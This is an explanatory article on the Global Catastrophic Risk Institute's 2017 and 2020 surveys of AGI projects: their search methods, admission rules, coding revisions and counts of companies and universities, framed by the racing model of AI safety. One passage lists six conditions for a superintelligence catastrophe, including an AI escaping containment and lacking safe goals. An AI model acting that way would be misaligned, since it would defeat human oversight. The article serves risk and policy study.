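# The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's Surveys of AGI Projects, 2017 and 2020

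## Why the Institute set out to list AGI projects

In reports published in 2017 and 2020, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute tried to list every group then working to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a kind of AI that could reason across a wide range of subjects, as people do. The Institute is a nonprofit, nonpartisan US think tank that studies events that could badly damage or destroy human civilization, and it has also published on nuclear war and asteroid collisions. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded it in 2011 after meeting at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, the main professional body for people who study risk. According to its 2023 annual report, only the two founders remained after two staff members left.

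Baum alone wrote the first survey, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, a 99-page working paper dated 12 November 2017. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum searched more widely for the second, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, and reused the first survey's design and some of its text. A grant from the Gordon R. Irlam Charitable Foundation paid for the second survey. Its title page carries a notice that the Institute's technical reports "have not necessarily gone through peer review", but several people commented on drafts, including Ben Goertzel and Marek Rosa, who both lead projects on the list. Project leaders can catch factual errors but are less well placed to judge how an outsider should classify their work.

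### What the surveys mean by AGI

Both surveys define AGI as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. Most AI is narrow, meaning it works within one field or set of tasks. The usual example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov but could do almost nothing else.

Generality and power are separate properties in this scheme. A general system needs some sophistication but not necessarily a lot, although people who talk about AGI usually assume that it would be highly capable. Human-level AI is about as intelligent as a person, but it need not think like one. Chess programs, for example, beat human players by brute-force search rather than intuition. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human intelligence, and writers on the subject often imagine it growing out of a "seed" AI that repeatedly improves its own design. Fitzgerald and colleagues chose the term "AGI"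 partly because researchers use it for their own work and have a society, a journal and a conference series under that name. Few researchers describe their projects as human-level AI or superintelligence, but Fitzgerald and colleagues counted any project described that way.

Three technical approaches appear among the projects. A cognitive architecture is a model of the overall structure of a mind, usually a computer program in which memory, perception and reasoning work together. Some of these models cover a single process, such as attention or emotion, but many aim at the whole mind, and that work overlaps with AGI. Brain emulation means reproducing a biological brain in a computer. Some writers treat it as distinct from AGI, as Barrett and Baum once did, but the surveys include it. Deep learning trains artificial neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, and it is the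 method behind today's large language models. Experts disagreed in 2020 about whether it could ever lead to AGI. The surveys include groups that did only deep learning if those groups explicitly said they were trying to build AGI.

### The gap in earlier work

The 2020 survey cites eleven earlier surveys of AGI, published between 2007 and 2016. All are technical, comparing how the systems work, how far each has got and which designs look promising. They also pick out notable examples instead of trying to list every project. That is reasonable for an engineer, who loses little by skipping an obscure project with a weak design, but a government using such a survey to decide which countries need to sign an agreement could miss one.

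A second body of writing, on the ethics, risk and politics of AGI, had the opposite weakness. Much of it concerned hypothetical developers who would proceed without enough regard for safety, and the people who would try to restrain them. Few of the writers had checked who the real developers were. In the newsletter announcing the 2017 paper, Baum wrote that research on AGI risk, including his own Institute's, had been "largely disconnected from the actual state of affairs" in the field.

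So he applied the questions from that second literature to real projects. The surveys record seven attributes of each project: the type of institution, whether the code is open-source, military connections, country, stated goals, engagement on safety, and size. Each attribute comes from a dispute on which facts about actual projects would have some bearing. Baum, Barrett, and the Institute's associates Grant Wilson and Roman Yampolskiy had written a fair part of this literature, and the choice of attributes reflects their concerns.

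### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the most formal of these arguments. It models a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

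How much a team will risk depends on how much it minds losing. In the model, a team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster 0, and a rival's success 1 − e, where e is called "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable anyone is, themselves included. A team that shaves a sliver off its safety gains a slightly better chance of winning, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival. Against that, it runs a slightly higher risk of disaster in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at

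s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety, if the formula comes out above 1. With μ at 1 and full enmity, two teams settle on a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams settle on one fifth, and the chance is 80 per cent. If enmity drops to a half, five teams run a risk of 60 per cent and two teams run none.

The surveys concluded from the model that risk rises when there are more projects, when each more strongly prefers its own AGI to other people's, and when the projects are closer in capability. The effect of closeness is clearest in the version of the model where every team knows every other team's capability. There the leader chooses a safety level s = Δ / e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The capabilities of the other teams don't matter, and the leader takes fewer precautions when the second team is close behind.

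These three lessons explain why the surveys counted projects and recorded their stated goals and size. Goals bear on enmity because projects with different goals for AGI have more reason to fear each other's success. Size stands in for capability, which Fitzgerald and colleagues say matters more but is hard to assess. Capability depends on talent, funding, computing power and management, about which projects often do not publish details, and on the quality of the technical approach, which experts dispute. The paper calls size a rough proxy that could even mislead.

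The surveys' totals can't be put into the model to calculate a risk. In the model, n is the number of serious contenders, all drawn from the same range of capability, while the surveys count anything from a large company laboratory to one person with a website. More teams also don't always increase the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than corner-cutting, extra teams lower the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. Research on collective action in other fields also finds that the effect of group size varies. Small groups often cooperate better when members have to watch one another, and large groups when the task needs pooled resources.

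Armstrong and colleagues were also surprised to find that the risk of disaster rises when teams know more about one another's capabilities. With two fully hostile teams and μ at 1, their formulas give a disaster risk of one half when no team knows any team's capability and two thirds when every team knows them all. This is a mild argument against publishing who is working on AGI and how big each group is. But the surveys use only public sources and measure capability very loosely, so they probably do little harm of this kind.

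### States, treaties and armies

On this account, a race between companies would be bad, and a race between states could be worse. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, worried that nations would compete to build AGI for the sake of "unchallenged economic and military dominance", and the surveys cite him for the possibility that such a contest would destabilise world politics. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that humanity might choose to restrict or slow advanced AI. Shulman (2011) answered that a lead in the technology may bring overwhelming military advantage, which could pull states into an arms race instead. If he was right, some AGI projects would probably have military connections, so the surveys recorded these as an attribute of each project. China had announced a plan to lead the world in AI, and Vladimir Putin had called AI "the future", but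 Fitzgerald and colleagues read these statements as mainly about narrow AI, so they did not settle whether states were competing to build AGI.

The location of AGI projects matters for the law. Wilson argued in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* that rules covering only some states would push dangerous work into the others. His example is Richard Seed, an American physicist who wanted to be the first to clone a human being and threatened to move to Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it. Countries might also refuse to regulate their own industries while competitors went unregulated. Wilson therefore proposed a single treaty for bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. A body of experts would decide when there were reasonable grounds for concern about a technology. States would then have to impose controls, and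 anyone who wanted to continue the work would have to rebut the concern. He considered bioengineering the only immediate danger of the three and AI a future one.

According to Fitzgerald and colleagues, the legal scholar Matthew Scherer examined how the US government might regulate AGI, preferred federal rules to state ones, and thought that federal rules could help prepare for a treaty. The choice between Scherer's approach and Wilson's treaty depends much on where the projects are. If nearly all the work takes place in the United States, federal rules would cover most of the problem and the treaty could wait, at least until developers start to move abroad. But if dozens of countries host serious projects, many of them would be outside the reach of American law.

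### Institutions, open code, goals and safety

Policies also fit some kinds of organisation better than others. Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox proposed that research institutions set up boards to review dangerous AGI work, modelled on those that review experiments on human subjects. Universities already have human-subjects boards, but start-ups usually don't. Goertzel distrusted large corporations, which in his view concentrate wealth and influence government policy in their own favour.

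Goertzel's remedy was to develop AGI as open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped develop the racing model, thought this could make things more dangerous, because everyone would have the same code and the race would tighten. In the model, open code shrinks Δ. Goertzel was worried about a concentration of power, and Bostrom about a reckless scramble. Counting open-source projects can't settle which danger is graver, but it can show how much of the field has already chosen open source. When Baum and colleagues asked a group of experts in 2011 to compare corporations, open-source communities and the US military as settings for AGI research, the experts disagreed, most of all about open-source communities and the military.

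Stated goals matter for reasons other than enmity. Some researchers pursue AGI for the sake of knowledge and others for its effects on the world. Fitzgerald and colleagues argue that the first group is more likely to treat building AGI as worthwhile in itself and to pay little attention to its dangers. Researchers also disagree about whom an AGI should serve. Bostrom and others proposed building one that would work out for itself what humanity wants. Goertzel and Hugo de Garis, another AGI researcher, held that AGI should benefit the cosmos as a whole. But Goertzel insisted that existing humans should decide for themselves whether to join the new world AGI would bring, while de Garis suggested that AGI might be worth creating even if it eliminated them. Yampolskiy thought that AGI should only ever be an expendable tool.

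On safety, some writers held that small errors in an AGI's goals could be catastrophic, so that every project should take extreme care. Others, Goertzel among them, thought that developers could train an AGI to have safe goals with a more ordinary degree of care. A third camp dismissed the danger as impossible or too remote to bother with. Barrett and Baum had broken one form of the catastrophe into six conditions, all of which must hold:

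- superintelligence is possible;
- someone builds the seed AI;
- nobody contains it;
- its makers fail to give it safe goals;
- it does not arrive at safe goals by itself;
- nothing deters it.

Developers directly influence several of these, so it matters how many of them take the problem seriously. Before 2017, nobody had tried to count how many did across the whole field.

Baum's search in 2017 found 45 projects in 30 countries. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72 active projects in 37 countries. Much of the increase comes from a better search. When they looked again at 2017, they found 70 projects that had been active then, in 36 countries. They regard their count of 72 as a lower bound.

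## How projects were found, admitted and compared across years

The totals of 45 projects in 2017 and 72 in 2020 depend on where the researchers looked and what they counted as a project. Baum began in 2017 by going through eleven technical surveys of AGI, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of AGI conference proceedings, and two online lists of AGI projects. He also ran keyword searches in Google and Google Scholar, drew on what he already knew, and followed up the names and links he found.

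A search like this finds academics, who publish, more easily than a start-up that has never submitted a conference paper or a programmer working alone at home. The older technical surveys also go out of date. Fitzgerald and colleagues list 69 "notable" projects that they considered but excluded. They say they considered 18 of these because of Ben Goertzel's 2014 review of AGI, and 15 of the 18 had apparently stopped.

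### New places to look in 2020

For the 2020 survey, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum repeated the 2017 search, reading the journal and the conference proceedings from 2018 to 2020, and added three sources. The first was Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies, many of them start-ups. The second was GitHub, a website where programmers share code and can tag a project with labels such as "AGI". The third was suggestions from readers of the 2017 survey. Olga Afanasjeva, Colin Hales and Marek Rosa suggested projects that Baum had missed. Fitzgerald and colleagues also list LinkedIn among the sites they searched, but they don't credit any project to it.

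The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute did most of the work on its 2020 survey between June and September of that year, and searched only in English. It still included a few projects described in other languages. One was He4o, a GitHub project by the Chinese programmer Jia Xiaogang, whose description the researchers read through Google Translate.

The 2020 list has 39 projects that were not on the 2017 list. Crunchbase produced 14 of them, GitHub 11 and readers one. The other 13 came from the kinds of source Baum had used before. Since 33 of the original 45 projects were still active, the old methods would have given 33 + 13 = 46 projects for 2020, one more than Baum found in 2017. An ordinary Google search would probably have found a few of the projects credited to Crunchbase and GitHub, which would raise that total slightly, but most of the apparent growth would still have come from looking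 in new places.

The new sources also affected what kinds of projects turned up. Crunchbase lists companies, and all 14 of the projects found there are private corporations, as are five of the 11 from GitHub and ten of the 14 from everywhere else. A search through research grants would probably have tilted the list towards universities. The second survey shows many more small companies than the first partly because Crunchbase was one of its sources.

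### The three-year rule

A candidate project counted as active in 2017 if it had made a visible update, such as a research paper, a website change or a blog post, between 2015 and 2017. For 2020, the window was 2018 to 2020. The update did not have to show progress on AGI, because a project might be keeping its research private. One update at any time in the window was enough, even if the project had since publicly shut down.

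This gives some odd results. Brain2Bot, a small company in Reno, Nevada, wanted to build an AGI with the "intuition and emotion of a real living being". Gunnar Newquist ran it from 2015 to 2019, so it counts as active in 2020, although the main website that Fitzgerald and colleagues list for it is a May 2018 copy from the Internet Archive. The list also includes Uber's AI laboratory, which Uber closed in 2020 when it dismissed about 3,000 employees during the pandemic. Another entry is Astrum, a Canadian start-up founded in 2019, whose founder had already taken a job elsewhere and may have left it with no full-time staff.

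The total of 72 is therefore the number of projects that showed some sign of activity after the start of 2018. The number active on any given day in 2020 must have been smaller, but the data don't show by how much. A shorter window could have missed small academic groups, which can easily go a year or two without publishing. The earlier window covers three full years, while the later one covers about 33 months because the researchers had mostly finished collecting data by September 2020.

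Projects were dated using the Internet Archive, which shows when a website first appeared, and the website itself, which often gives an earlier founding date. If a website went up in 2018 but gives 2016 as the project's start, the project counts as active in both survey years. This is sensible, though it relies on founders' own accounts of when they started. It also added to the 2017 figures six projects that nobody could have found in 2017, because they had no public presence yet.

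The researchers do not seem to have applied the rule evenly. Automorph, which aimed to write programs "potentially capable of understanding, learning, and doing anything", operated from April to September 2017, according to its founder's LinkedIn profile. That is inside the earlier window, yet Automorph appears only among the excluded projects, as "apparently inactive", and is missing from the revised count for 2017. BasicAI, another small project that had gone quiet by 2018, is in that count. MicroPsi, a model of the mind led by Joscha Bach, is listed as inactive in 2020, although its entry lists Bach as its leader until 2019. There may be a good reason, such as a lack of visible updates after 2017, but the entry doesn't give one. One or two misplaced projects make little difference to a total of about 70, but they matter more for the change between 2017 and 2020, which is only two projects.

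### Five groups of candidates

Fitzgerald and colleagues put every candidate into one of five groups:

- **Active projects.** These 72 were working towards AGI at some point in 2018–2020.
- **Inactive projects.** These five were working towards AGI in 2015–2017 and had stopped by 2018, and the researchers had new or changed information to record about them.
- **Other notable projects.** These 69 are related to AGI, but they had stopped, were not building anything, or were not about AGI.
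- **Other projects.** These 39 described themselves as working on AGI but showed little sign of doing so.
- **Projects not worth including.** The paper has no list or count of these.

The inactive group includes only five of the 13 projects that were active in 2017 but had stopped by 2020. Twelve of the 13 came from Baum's original list, and the other was BasicAI, which was found in the second survey only after it had ended. Four of Baum's twelve needed new codes and went into the inactive group with BasicAI. The other eight needed none, so they are listed among the notable projects with their 2017 codes unchanged. The statistics for 2017 still include them.

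Most of the notable projects are listed to show where the boundary for inclusion lies, and each entry gives a reason for considering the project and a reason for leaving it out. Forty of the 69 had stopped, 29 were not AGI and 15 did no relevant research and development, and some fit more than one of these categories. The entries include computer chips modelled on the brain, national neuroscience programmes, and two groups that study how to make advanced AI safe, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The researchers did not try to make this list complete.

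However, they looked carefully at seven large technology companies and found no AGI project at Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony or Twitter. This finding is more convincing for some companies than for others. According to its entry, Apple publishes little about its research and has a reputation for secrecy, so the lack of a known project there is weak evidence that none existed.

### Projects that claimed AGI and showed little of it

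The 39 "other projects" are a by-product of the new search. (The active list also has 39 new projects, by coincidence.) Most are small companies listed on Crunchbase, or pages on GitHub, that used words like "AGI" or "superintelligence" about work that did not appear to involve either. They include a program that plays checkers, a Python library for handling dates and times, and several reading lists. MetaQuants, an investment platform, had a Crunchbase profile mentioning AGI and a website that no longer worked.

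Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that some of these people used the term to attract attention, for instance from search engines. They also allow that some of the 39 may have been doing real AGI research out of public view.

Adding all 39 to the active list would raise the total from 72 to 111, but the date-and-time library clearly does not belong there. A few others are harder to classify because they resemble projects on the active list. A company called AI Machine claimed that its assistant, Lisa, was true AGI and ran on a cognitive architecture, yet Lisa is among the 39. Astrum is among the 72, although its entry cites a mission statement about making AGI "a reality within the next decade" but no paper, code or product. The researchers do not explain how much visible work a project needed to be put on the active list. Requiring visible work is also in some tension with the three-year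 rule, which let an update count without showing any work on AGI because that work might be private. A private project could therefore satisfy the three-year rule and still be excluded for showing too little work.

### The deep learning rule

The most consequential admission decision was to include groups that did only deep learning or related work if they explicitly stated that they were trying to build AGI, and to exclude them otherwise. For example, Real AI, a small Hong Kong company on the 2017 list, did its technical research in deep learning and qualified because it presented that research as a route to AGI.

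Fitzgerald and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out deep learning projects that did not openly aim at AGI. By then there was far too much deep learning research to examine one project at a time, and including it would have swamped everything else, so that the survey ended up reporting the "unremarkable finding" that a lot of people were doing deep learning. The groups that openly aimed at AGI were few enough to examine individually and, in the researchers' view, more informative.

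Both reasons concern what a small team could usefully survey, not whether deep learning could lead to AGI. The researchers cite people on both sides of that question but do not take a position. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that deep learning might be extended into AGI. Gary Marcus and Claes Strannegård were among those who thought AGI would need other kinds of algorithm, and both had been developing alternatives. Marcus had co-founded the start-up that became Uber's AI laboratory, and Strannegård led Animats, a project that models AGI on animal intelligence. The rule still leaves most deep learning work off the list, much as if the researchers had agreed with the sceptics.

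The rule also sets different requirements for different kinds of researchers. A project outside deep learning could qualify if it was building something that people consider to be AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. ACT-R, led by the psychologist John Anderson at Carnegie Mellon University, is a theory of human thinking with software for simulating it. It is on the list even though its website described it purely as academic research. A neural network laboratory with equally broad ambitions would be listed only if it had made a public statement about AGI.

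Relying on explicit statements may have been the only workable method, since deciding whether each deep learning group was "really" pursuing generality would have required thousands of contestable judgements. But it made inclusion depend on how willing people were to use the term "AGI", and in 2020 an ambitious laboratory could have had reasons to avoid it. Researchers who thought talk of AGI sounded unserious would have been left out along with those who had no interest in AGI.

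### Cases near the boundary

OpenAI is on both the 2017 and 2020 lists and clearly qualifies under the deep learning rule. Deep learning was its main method, but its website described its purpose as "discovering and enacting the path to safe artificial general intelligence", and in 2019 Microsoft invested a billion dollars in it explicitly to develop AGI.

Fitzgerald and colleagues left Google Brain, one of Google's main AI research groups, out of the 2020 survey as "not sufficiently focused on AGI". Its researchers had worked on AGI with DeepMind, Google's London-based laboratory, which is on both lists, but most of Google Brain's work was machine learning without a stated aim of generality.

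Excluding Google Brain looks reasonable on its own, but less so beside two Chinese laboratories that the survey included. Baidu Research claimed in 2018 to be working on AGI, but by 2020 AGI did not seem to be a significant theme there. Tencent's AI laboratory stated no interest in AGI on its website, but after its software beat top players of a popular online game in 2019, Tencent said such work would eventually bring it closer to AGI. The survey included Tencent because of that remark, yet left out Google Brain even though it had collaborated on AGI. This is defensible under the wording of the rule, which depends on a group's stated aim, but it means the list records which companies talked about AGI at least as much as which ones worked on it.

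The surveys include the Blue Brain project in Lausanne, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram had led since 2005, because they count brain emulation as AGI. The project's stated goal, "to build biologically detailed digital reconstructions and simulations of the mouse brain", does not mention artificial intelligence. But the surveys' definition of AGI requires breadth, not human ability, and a complete simulation of a mouse's brain could presumably do the range of things a mouse can do. Someone who thinks of AGI as a machine that could do a person's job would probably leave Blue Brain out.

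The researchers excluded the BRAIN Initiative, a large American programme to map how brain cells and circuits work, because it was doing basic neuroscience and was not trying to build anything. This distinction is not always clear. They included the China Brain Project, although it too was mainly about basic and clinical neuroscience, together with computing inspired by the brain. Its leader had written that learning from the brain was a promising way to build "more general machine intelligence".

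Decisions like these matter more when the project is large. The 2020 survey rates only four projects as large, and two of them are Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, which Markram also founded. Excluding both would leave only OpenAI and DeepMind in that group, but would barely change the total, which would fall from 72 to 70.

### Turning evidence into categories

Once a project was on the list, the researchers coded it, which in social science means reading text about a subject and sorting what it contains into categories. They could then count projects by type and report, for example, "one academic project and three government projects". Fitzgerald and colleagues took their first categories from earlier writing on AGI and from their own knowledge, and adjusted them as they read.

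Some codes need no judgement, such as recording the University of Southern California as an academic institution in the United States. Others do, including whether something is an AGI project at all. The researchers quote Goertzel's description of the AGI community as a "fuzzy set", meaning a group whose members belong to it to varying degrees, and they call their approach "fundamentally interpretive". Other people might sort the same sources differently, or find different sources. The researchers ask readers to take the results as one view of the field.

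Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum don't describe having two people code the same projects separately and reporting how often they agreed, which is a common check in research of this kind. They did the coding mainly themselves, with some research assistance, and don't say who coded which project. There is therefore no figure for how often another careful reader would have reached the same answers. Disagreement would probably be close to zero on whether a project is at a university, and considerably higher on what a company's slogan reveals about its goals.

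They did make the work easy to check. The appendices have a page or so on each active project, giving its codes, quotations from its website or papers, and links to the sources. Where they thought about a code and decided against it, they often explain why. This is how a reader can find places where the coding wobbles. Leabra, a computer model of the brain led by Randall O'Reilly, is one of them. In the introduction to the list, the researchers explain that the 2017 survey had overlooked a paper and should have coded Leabra as moderate on safety, a category for projects that acknowledge the issue without doing dedicated work on it. In Leabra's own entry, on the strength of a 2017 paper with "some initial ideas to make neuromorphic AGI safer", they code it as active on safety, which is the category for dedicated work. Either answer is arguable, and one of the two is presumably a slip. (Another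 slip may confuse anyone who goes to the original: the same introduction gives the number of active projects as 70, although 72 entries follow.)

### Three sets of projects

Because the search methods changed, comparing the 45 projects found in 2017 with the 72 found in 2020 is not a fair measure of growth. Fitzgerald and colleagues therefore checked which of the newly found projects had already existed in 2017. This gave them three sets of projects, all coded under the 2020 rules.

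| Set | Projects | How the number arises |
|---|---|---|
| Original 2017 set | 45 | The projects Baum found in 2017 |
| Revised 2017 set | 70 | 45 + 24 found in 2020 and still active + 1 found in 2020 that had ended |
| 2020 set | 72 | 70 − 13 that stopped + 15 that started |

Of the 39 projects new to the list in 2020, 24 had already been active in 2017 and 15 became active later. Those 24, the 45 in Baum's 2017 survey, and BasicAI make 70 projects active in 2017. By 2020, BasicAI and 12 of Baum's projects had stopped, leaving 57. The 15 newer projects bring the 2020 total to 72.

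The total rose by 27 between the original 2017 set and the 2020 set. Of that rise, 25 came from revising the 2017 set, mostly because of better searching and in six cases because projects became visible only later. The remaining two are the net increase between 2017 and 2020. Change in the field should therefore be measured by comparing the revised 2017 set with the 2020 set, and on that basis the researchers concluded that there had been little change overall.

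The list grew by only two projects in three years, but 13 of the original 70 stopped and 15 others started, so about a fifth of the list turned over. In some cases, people from a project that ended moved to another project on the list. Microsoft bought Maluuba, a Montreal company that hoped to reach AGI by building machines that could read, and absorbed its staff into Microsoft's own research group. Strannegård let a project called Alice in Wonderland lapse and carried on with Animats. Each ending lowered the count by one, although much the same people kept working.

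The paper also lists some related work as separate projects. The researchers set aside Tsvi Achler's unnamed neural network project at Los Alamos National Laboratory as inactive, but listed Optimizing Mind, a company that Achler led, as active. Goertzel leads two active projects, OpenCog and SingularityNET, and SingularityNET uses OpenCog's technology. Someone else might have counted these two as one. The total depends partly on how projects are divided, and the paper has no rule for dividing them.

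### Whether the 2017 total is still too low

Another reason to be careful with the figure of 70 is that the 2020 search probably missed some projects that had already stopped. Of the 45 projects that Baum found in 2017, 12 (27 per cent) had stopped by 2020. Of the 25 projects that the second survey added to the 2017 figures, only one (4 per cent) had stopped. The added projects were generally small, so it would be surprising if they had really been so much more likely to survive. Projects that had started, run for a year or two and stopped would have been harder to find in 2020 than those that were still active.

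Fitzgerald and colleagues could not search Crunchbase and GitHub as those sites stood in 2017, so they might have missed profiles that had since disappeared. They thought this unlikely because both sites tend to keep profiles online after a project ends, and they judged that 70 was at least roughly the number of projects a search of the two sites in 2017 would have found. This is a fair answer to the worry about deleted profiles, but it does not explain why only one dead project was found. A profile that stays online can still be hard to find, or contain too little information to show when the work took place.

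If the missed projects stopped at the same rate as Baum's, 33 in every 45 would have survived. The 24 missed projects that did survive would then imply about 33 missed projects in all, instead of 25, and the true figure for 2017 would be around 78. On that assumption, the number of projects fell by about six between 2017 and 2020.

This calculation is an illustration, not an estimate to rely on. Many of the projects Baum listed were academic and ended when a professor moved or retired, and companies may last for longer or shorter periods. The 2020 total also omits projects that had not yet gone public. The arithmetic supports the conclusion that the number of projects changed by a handful at most, but these data don't show whether it rose or fell.

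### The 46 changed codes

Finding more projects was not the only change. The researchers also revised how they described projects that Baum had already covered, and they report 46 data points that differ from the 2017 survey. They divide these by cause:

| Attribute | The project changed | The coding rules changed | Correction of an error or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner countries | 9 | 2 | 1 |
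| Size | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Stated goals | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Institution type | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Military connections | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Engagement on safety | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Lead country | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Open-source code | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 18 | 6 |

The first column lists real changes to the projects. OpenAI was purely a nonprofit in 2017 but had set up a for-profit company by 2020, and Animats gained a partner in Australia. The second column lists changes made because the researchers had become stricter or more precise, although the projects themselves had stayed the same. AERA, a project led by Kristinn Thórisson in Iceland, lost Switzerland as a partner country because informal collaboration no longer counted. The last column lists corrections, including those to Leabra's safety code and to the lead country of the company Susaro, which was changed from the United Kingdom to the United States.

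SingularityNET, an online marketplace meant to let many separate AI programs work together, accounts for two of the 46. Baum gave its lead country as China. Under the stricter 2020 rules, the same evidence was not enough to identify a country, so the 2017 code became "unspecified". New information then pointed to the Netherlands, which became the 2020 code. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted the country code both as a change of rules and as a change in the project. Counting each affected code only once gives a total of 45.

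The 2020 survey describes its 45 changes to the 2017 codes as a low degree of change, which is right for the survey as a whole. Each project has eight codes, because the country attribute covers both lead and partner countries, so Baum's 45 projects have 360 codes. One in eight of these changed, and half of the changes reflect things the projects did. The 39 new projects added 312 codes, so adding projects altered the survey's findings far more than recoding the old ones did.

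Twenty-eight of the 45 original projects had at least one code changed, so anyone looking up a single project in the 2017 paper has a good chance of finding something out of date. The six corrections are only the mistakes the researchers noticed when they reviewed their own work. A fresh reader might have found others, so the corrections don't give an error rate.

The new rules affected size more than any other attribute. The 2017 survey used informal estimates, while the 2020 survey tied each category to an approximate number of full-time staff. Ten of the 45 projects changed category as a result. Five, including Blue Brain, moved up one category and five, including OpenCog, moved down one. These changes partly cancel out in the totals, but the 2017 size for any one project may be a category too high or too low by the 2020 standard.

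## Companies, universities and the size of projects

AGI projects were most commonly based at universities in Baum's 2017 list and at private companies in Fitzgerald and colleagues' 2020 list. Most of this difference arose because the 2020 survey looked in new places, though some of the field did move from universities into business in those three years.

### Six types of institution

Each project got one or two of six codes for the type of institution behind it. "Academic" means a college or university, including public ones. "Government" covers institutions such as national laboratories, and "nonprofit" covers organisations other than universities that have formal nonprofit status. "Public corporation" means a company that issues shares to the public, and "private corporation" means one that doesn't. "None" is for projects with no formal institution, often a single programmer with a GitHub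 page.

A project with two institution types counts under both, and no project had more than two. For a second institution to count, the project's website or another key document had to recognise the partnership formally, and the institution had to have been active in the previous three years. Co-authoring papers wasn't enough. IBM, for example, supplied researchers to help set up Blue Brain's supercomputer, but this was judged too small a contribution to make Blue Brain partly corporate.

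Four projects had two institution types in 2020. Soar, a model of the mind dating from 1981, involves both the University of Michigan and a spin-off company called SoarTech. FLOWERS, a French robotics project, involves a public college and a government research institute. OpenAI and SingularityNET each combine a nonprofit with a for-profit company. Because of these double entries, the types in each column below add up to more than the number of projects.

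| Type of institution | Original 2017 set | Revised 2017 set | 2020 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private corporation | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Academic | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Public corporation | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Nonprofit | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| None | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Projects with two types | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| All projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |

The codes describe little beyond a project's legal form. DeepMind counts as a public corporation because Google owns it. The private corporations include both OpenAI, with a billion dollars from Microsoft, and Fairy Tale Artificial General Intelligence Solutions, the project of one self-employed programmer whose Dublin company was dissolved in March 2020.

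### More companies, mostly because of the search

The number of private corporations rose by 28 between the original 2017 set and the 2020 set. Baum had missed 21 that already existed in 2017, so the actual rise over the three years was seven. According to the project entries, eight new companies appeared, and OpenAI and SingularityNET each added a for-profit arm. But two companies in the 2017 set stopped (Real AI, and VICTOR, a small American project), and Uber's laboratory moved to the public column when Uber became a public corporation.

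Even the rise of seven companies is uncertain. All 21 companies added to the 2017 figures were still active in 2020, while two of Baum's 11 had stopped. If the missed companies failed at the same rate as Baum's, about five more were active in 2017 that nobody has found, and the rise would shrink to two. But the six projects that were active in 2017 and not yet public were all private corporations, and if a similar number were not yet public in 2020, that year's count is about six too low. The two corrections roughly cancel, so seven is a reasonable guess at the rise, though the uncertainty is about as large as the rise itself.

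### Fewer universities

The wider search raised the 2017 count of academic projects only from 20 to 21. By 2020 the count had fallen to 15, because seven projects had stopped and one had started. The fall therefore reflects a change in the field rather than in the search method.

Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to people leaving, and name five. Claes Strannegård moved from Alice in Wonderland to Animats. Itamar Arel, who led the DeSTIN project at the University of Tennessee, went to Syntiant Corp and McD Tech Labs. Pat Langley, who had led the Icarus project at Stanford, became a professor at Auckland. Joscha Bach of MicroPsi joined the AI Foundation. Stuart Shapiro retired from the State University of New York at Buffalo, which ended the SNePS project. For the other two projects, MLECOG and SiMA, the researchers give no explanation beyond apparent inactivity.

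Only two of the five, Arel and Bach, appear to have clearly left university research, and Strannegård's new project is also academic. The pattern shows how much an academic project depends on one professor more than it shows a move to industry. Leabra continued when Randall O'Reilly moved from Colorado to California because he took it with him. AIXI, a mathematical theory of the most intelligent possible machine, is still on the list, although its leader, Marcus Hutter, was on leave at DeepMind and may have paused the work.

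The researchers expect this to continue, since senior academics lead several of the remaining projects and will retire. That seems right, though retirements alone don't make a field shrink. Only one academic project started after 2017, which is stronger evidence of decline. Some young academics may have preferred deep learning, which the admission rule mostly excluded.

### Whether AGI research had begun to pay

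If companies were multiplying, one possible reason is that AGI research had begun to earn money. Baum had called this "profit-R&D synergy" in 2017, meaning that long-term research on AGI brings short-term profits. A company in that position can sell what it learns along the way and put the money back into its research.

If the synergy is strong, more companies will do AGI research, and they will have more to lose from rules that restrict it. Baum warned in 2017 that this could make policy much more difficult. A company that loses money on AGI, or treats it as a distant hope, might abandon or slow its research with less resistance.

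Fitzgerald and colleagues say that the rise in private corporations "may constitute evidence" of growing synergy, but they also note that interest in AI of every kind grew between 2017 and 2020, and the few additional AGI companies could simply be part of that growth. It would help to know whether AGI companies multiplied faster than other AI companies, or whether the existing ones were growing on their own earnings, but the survey has no comparison group and no figures for revenue or profit.

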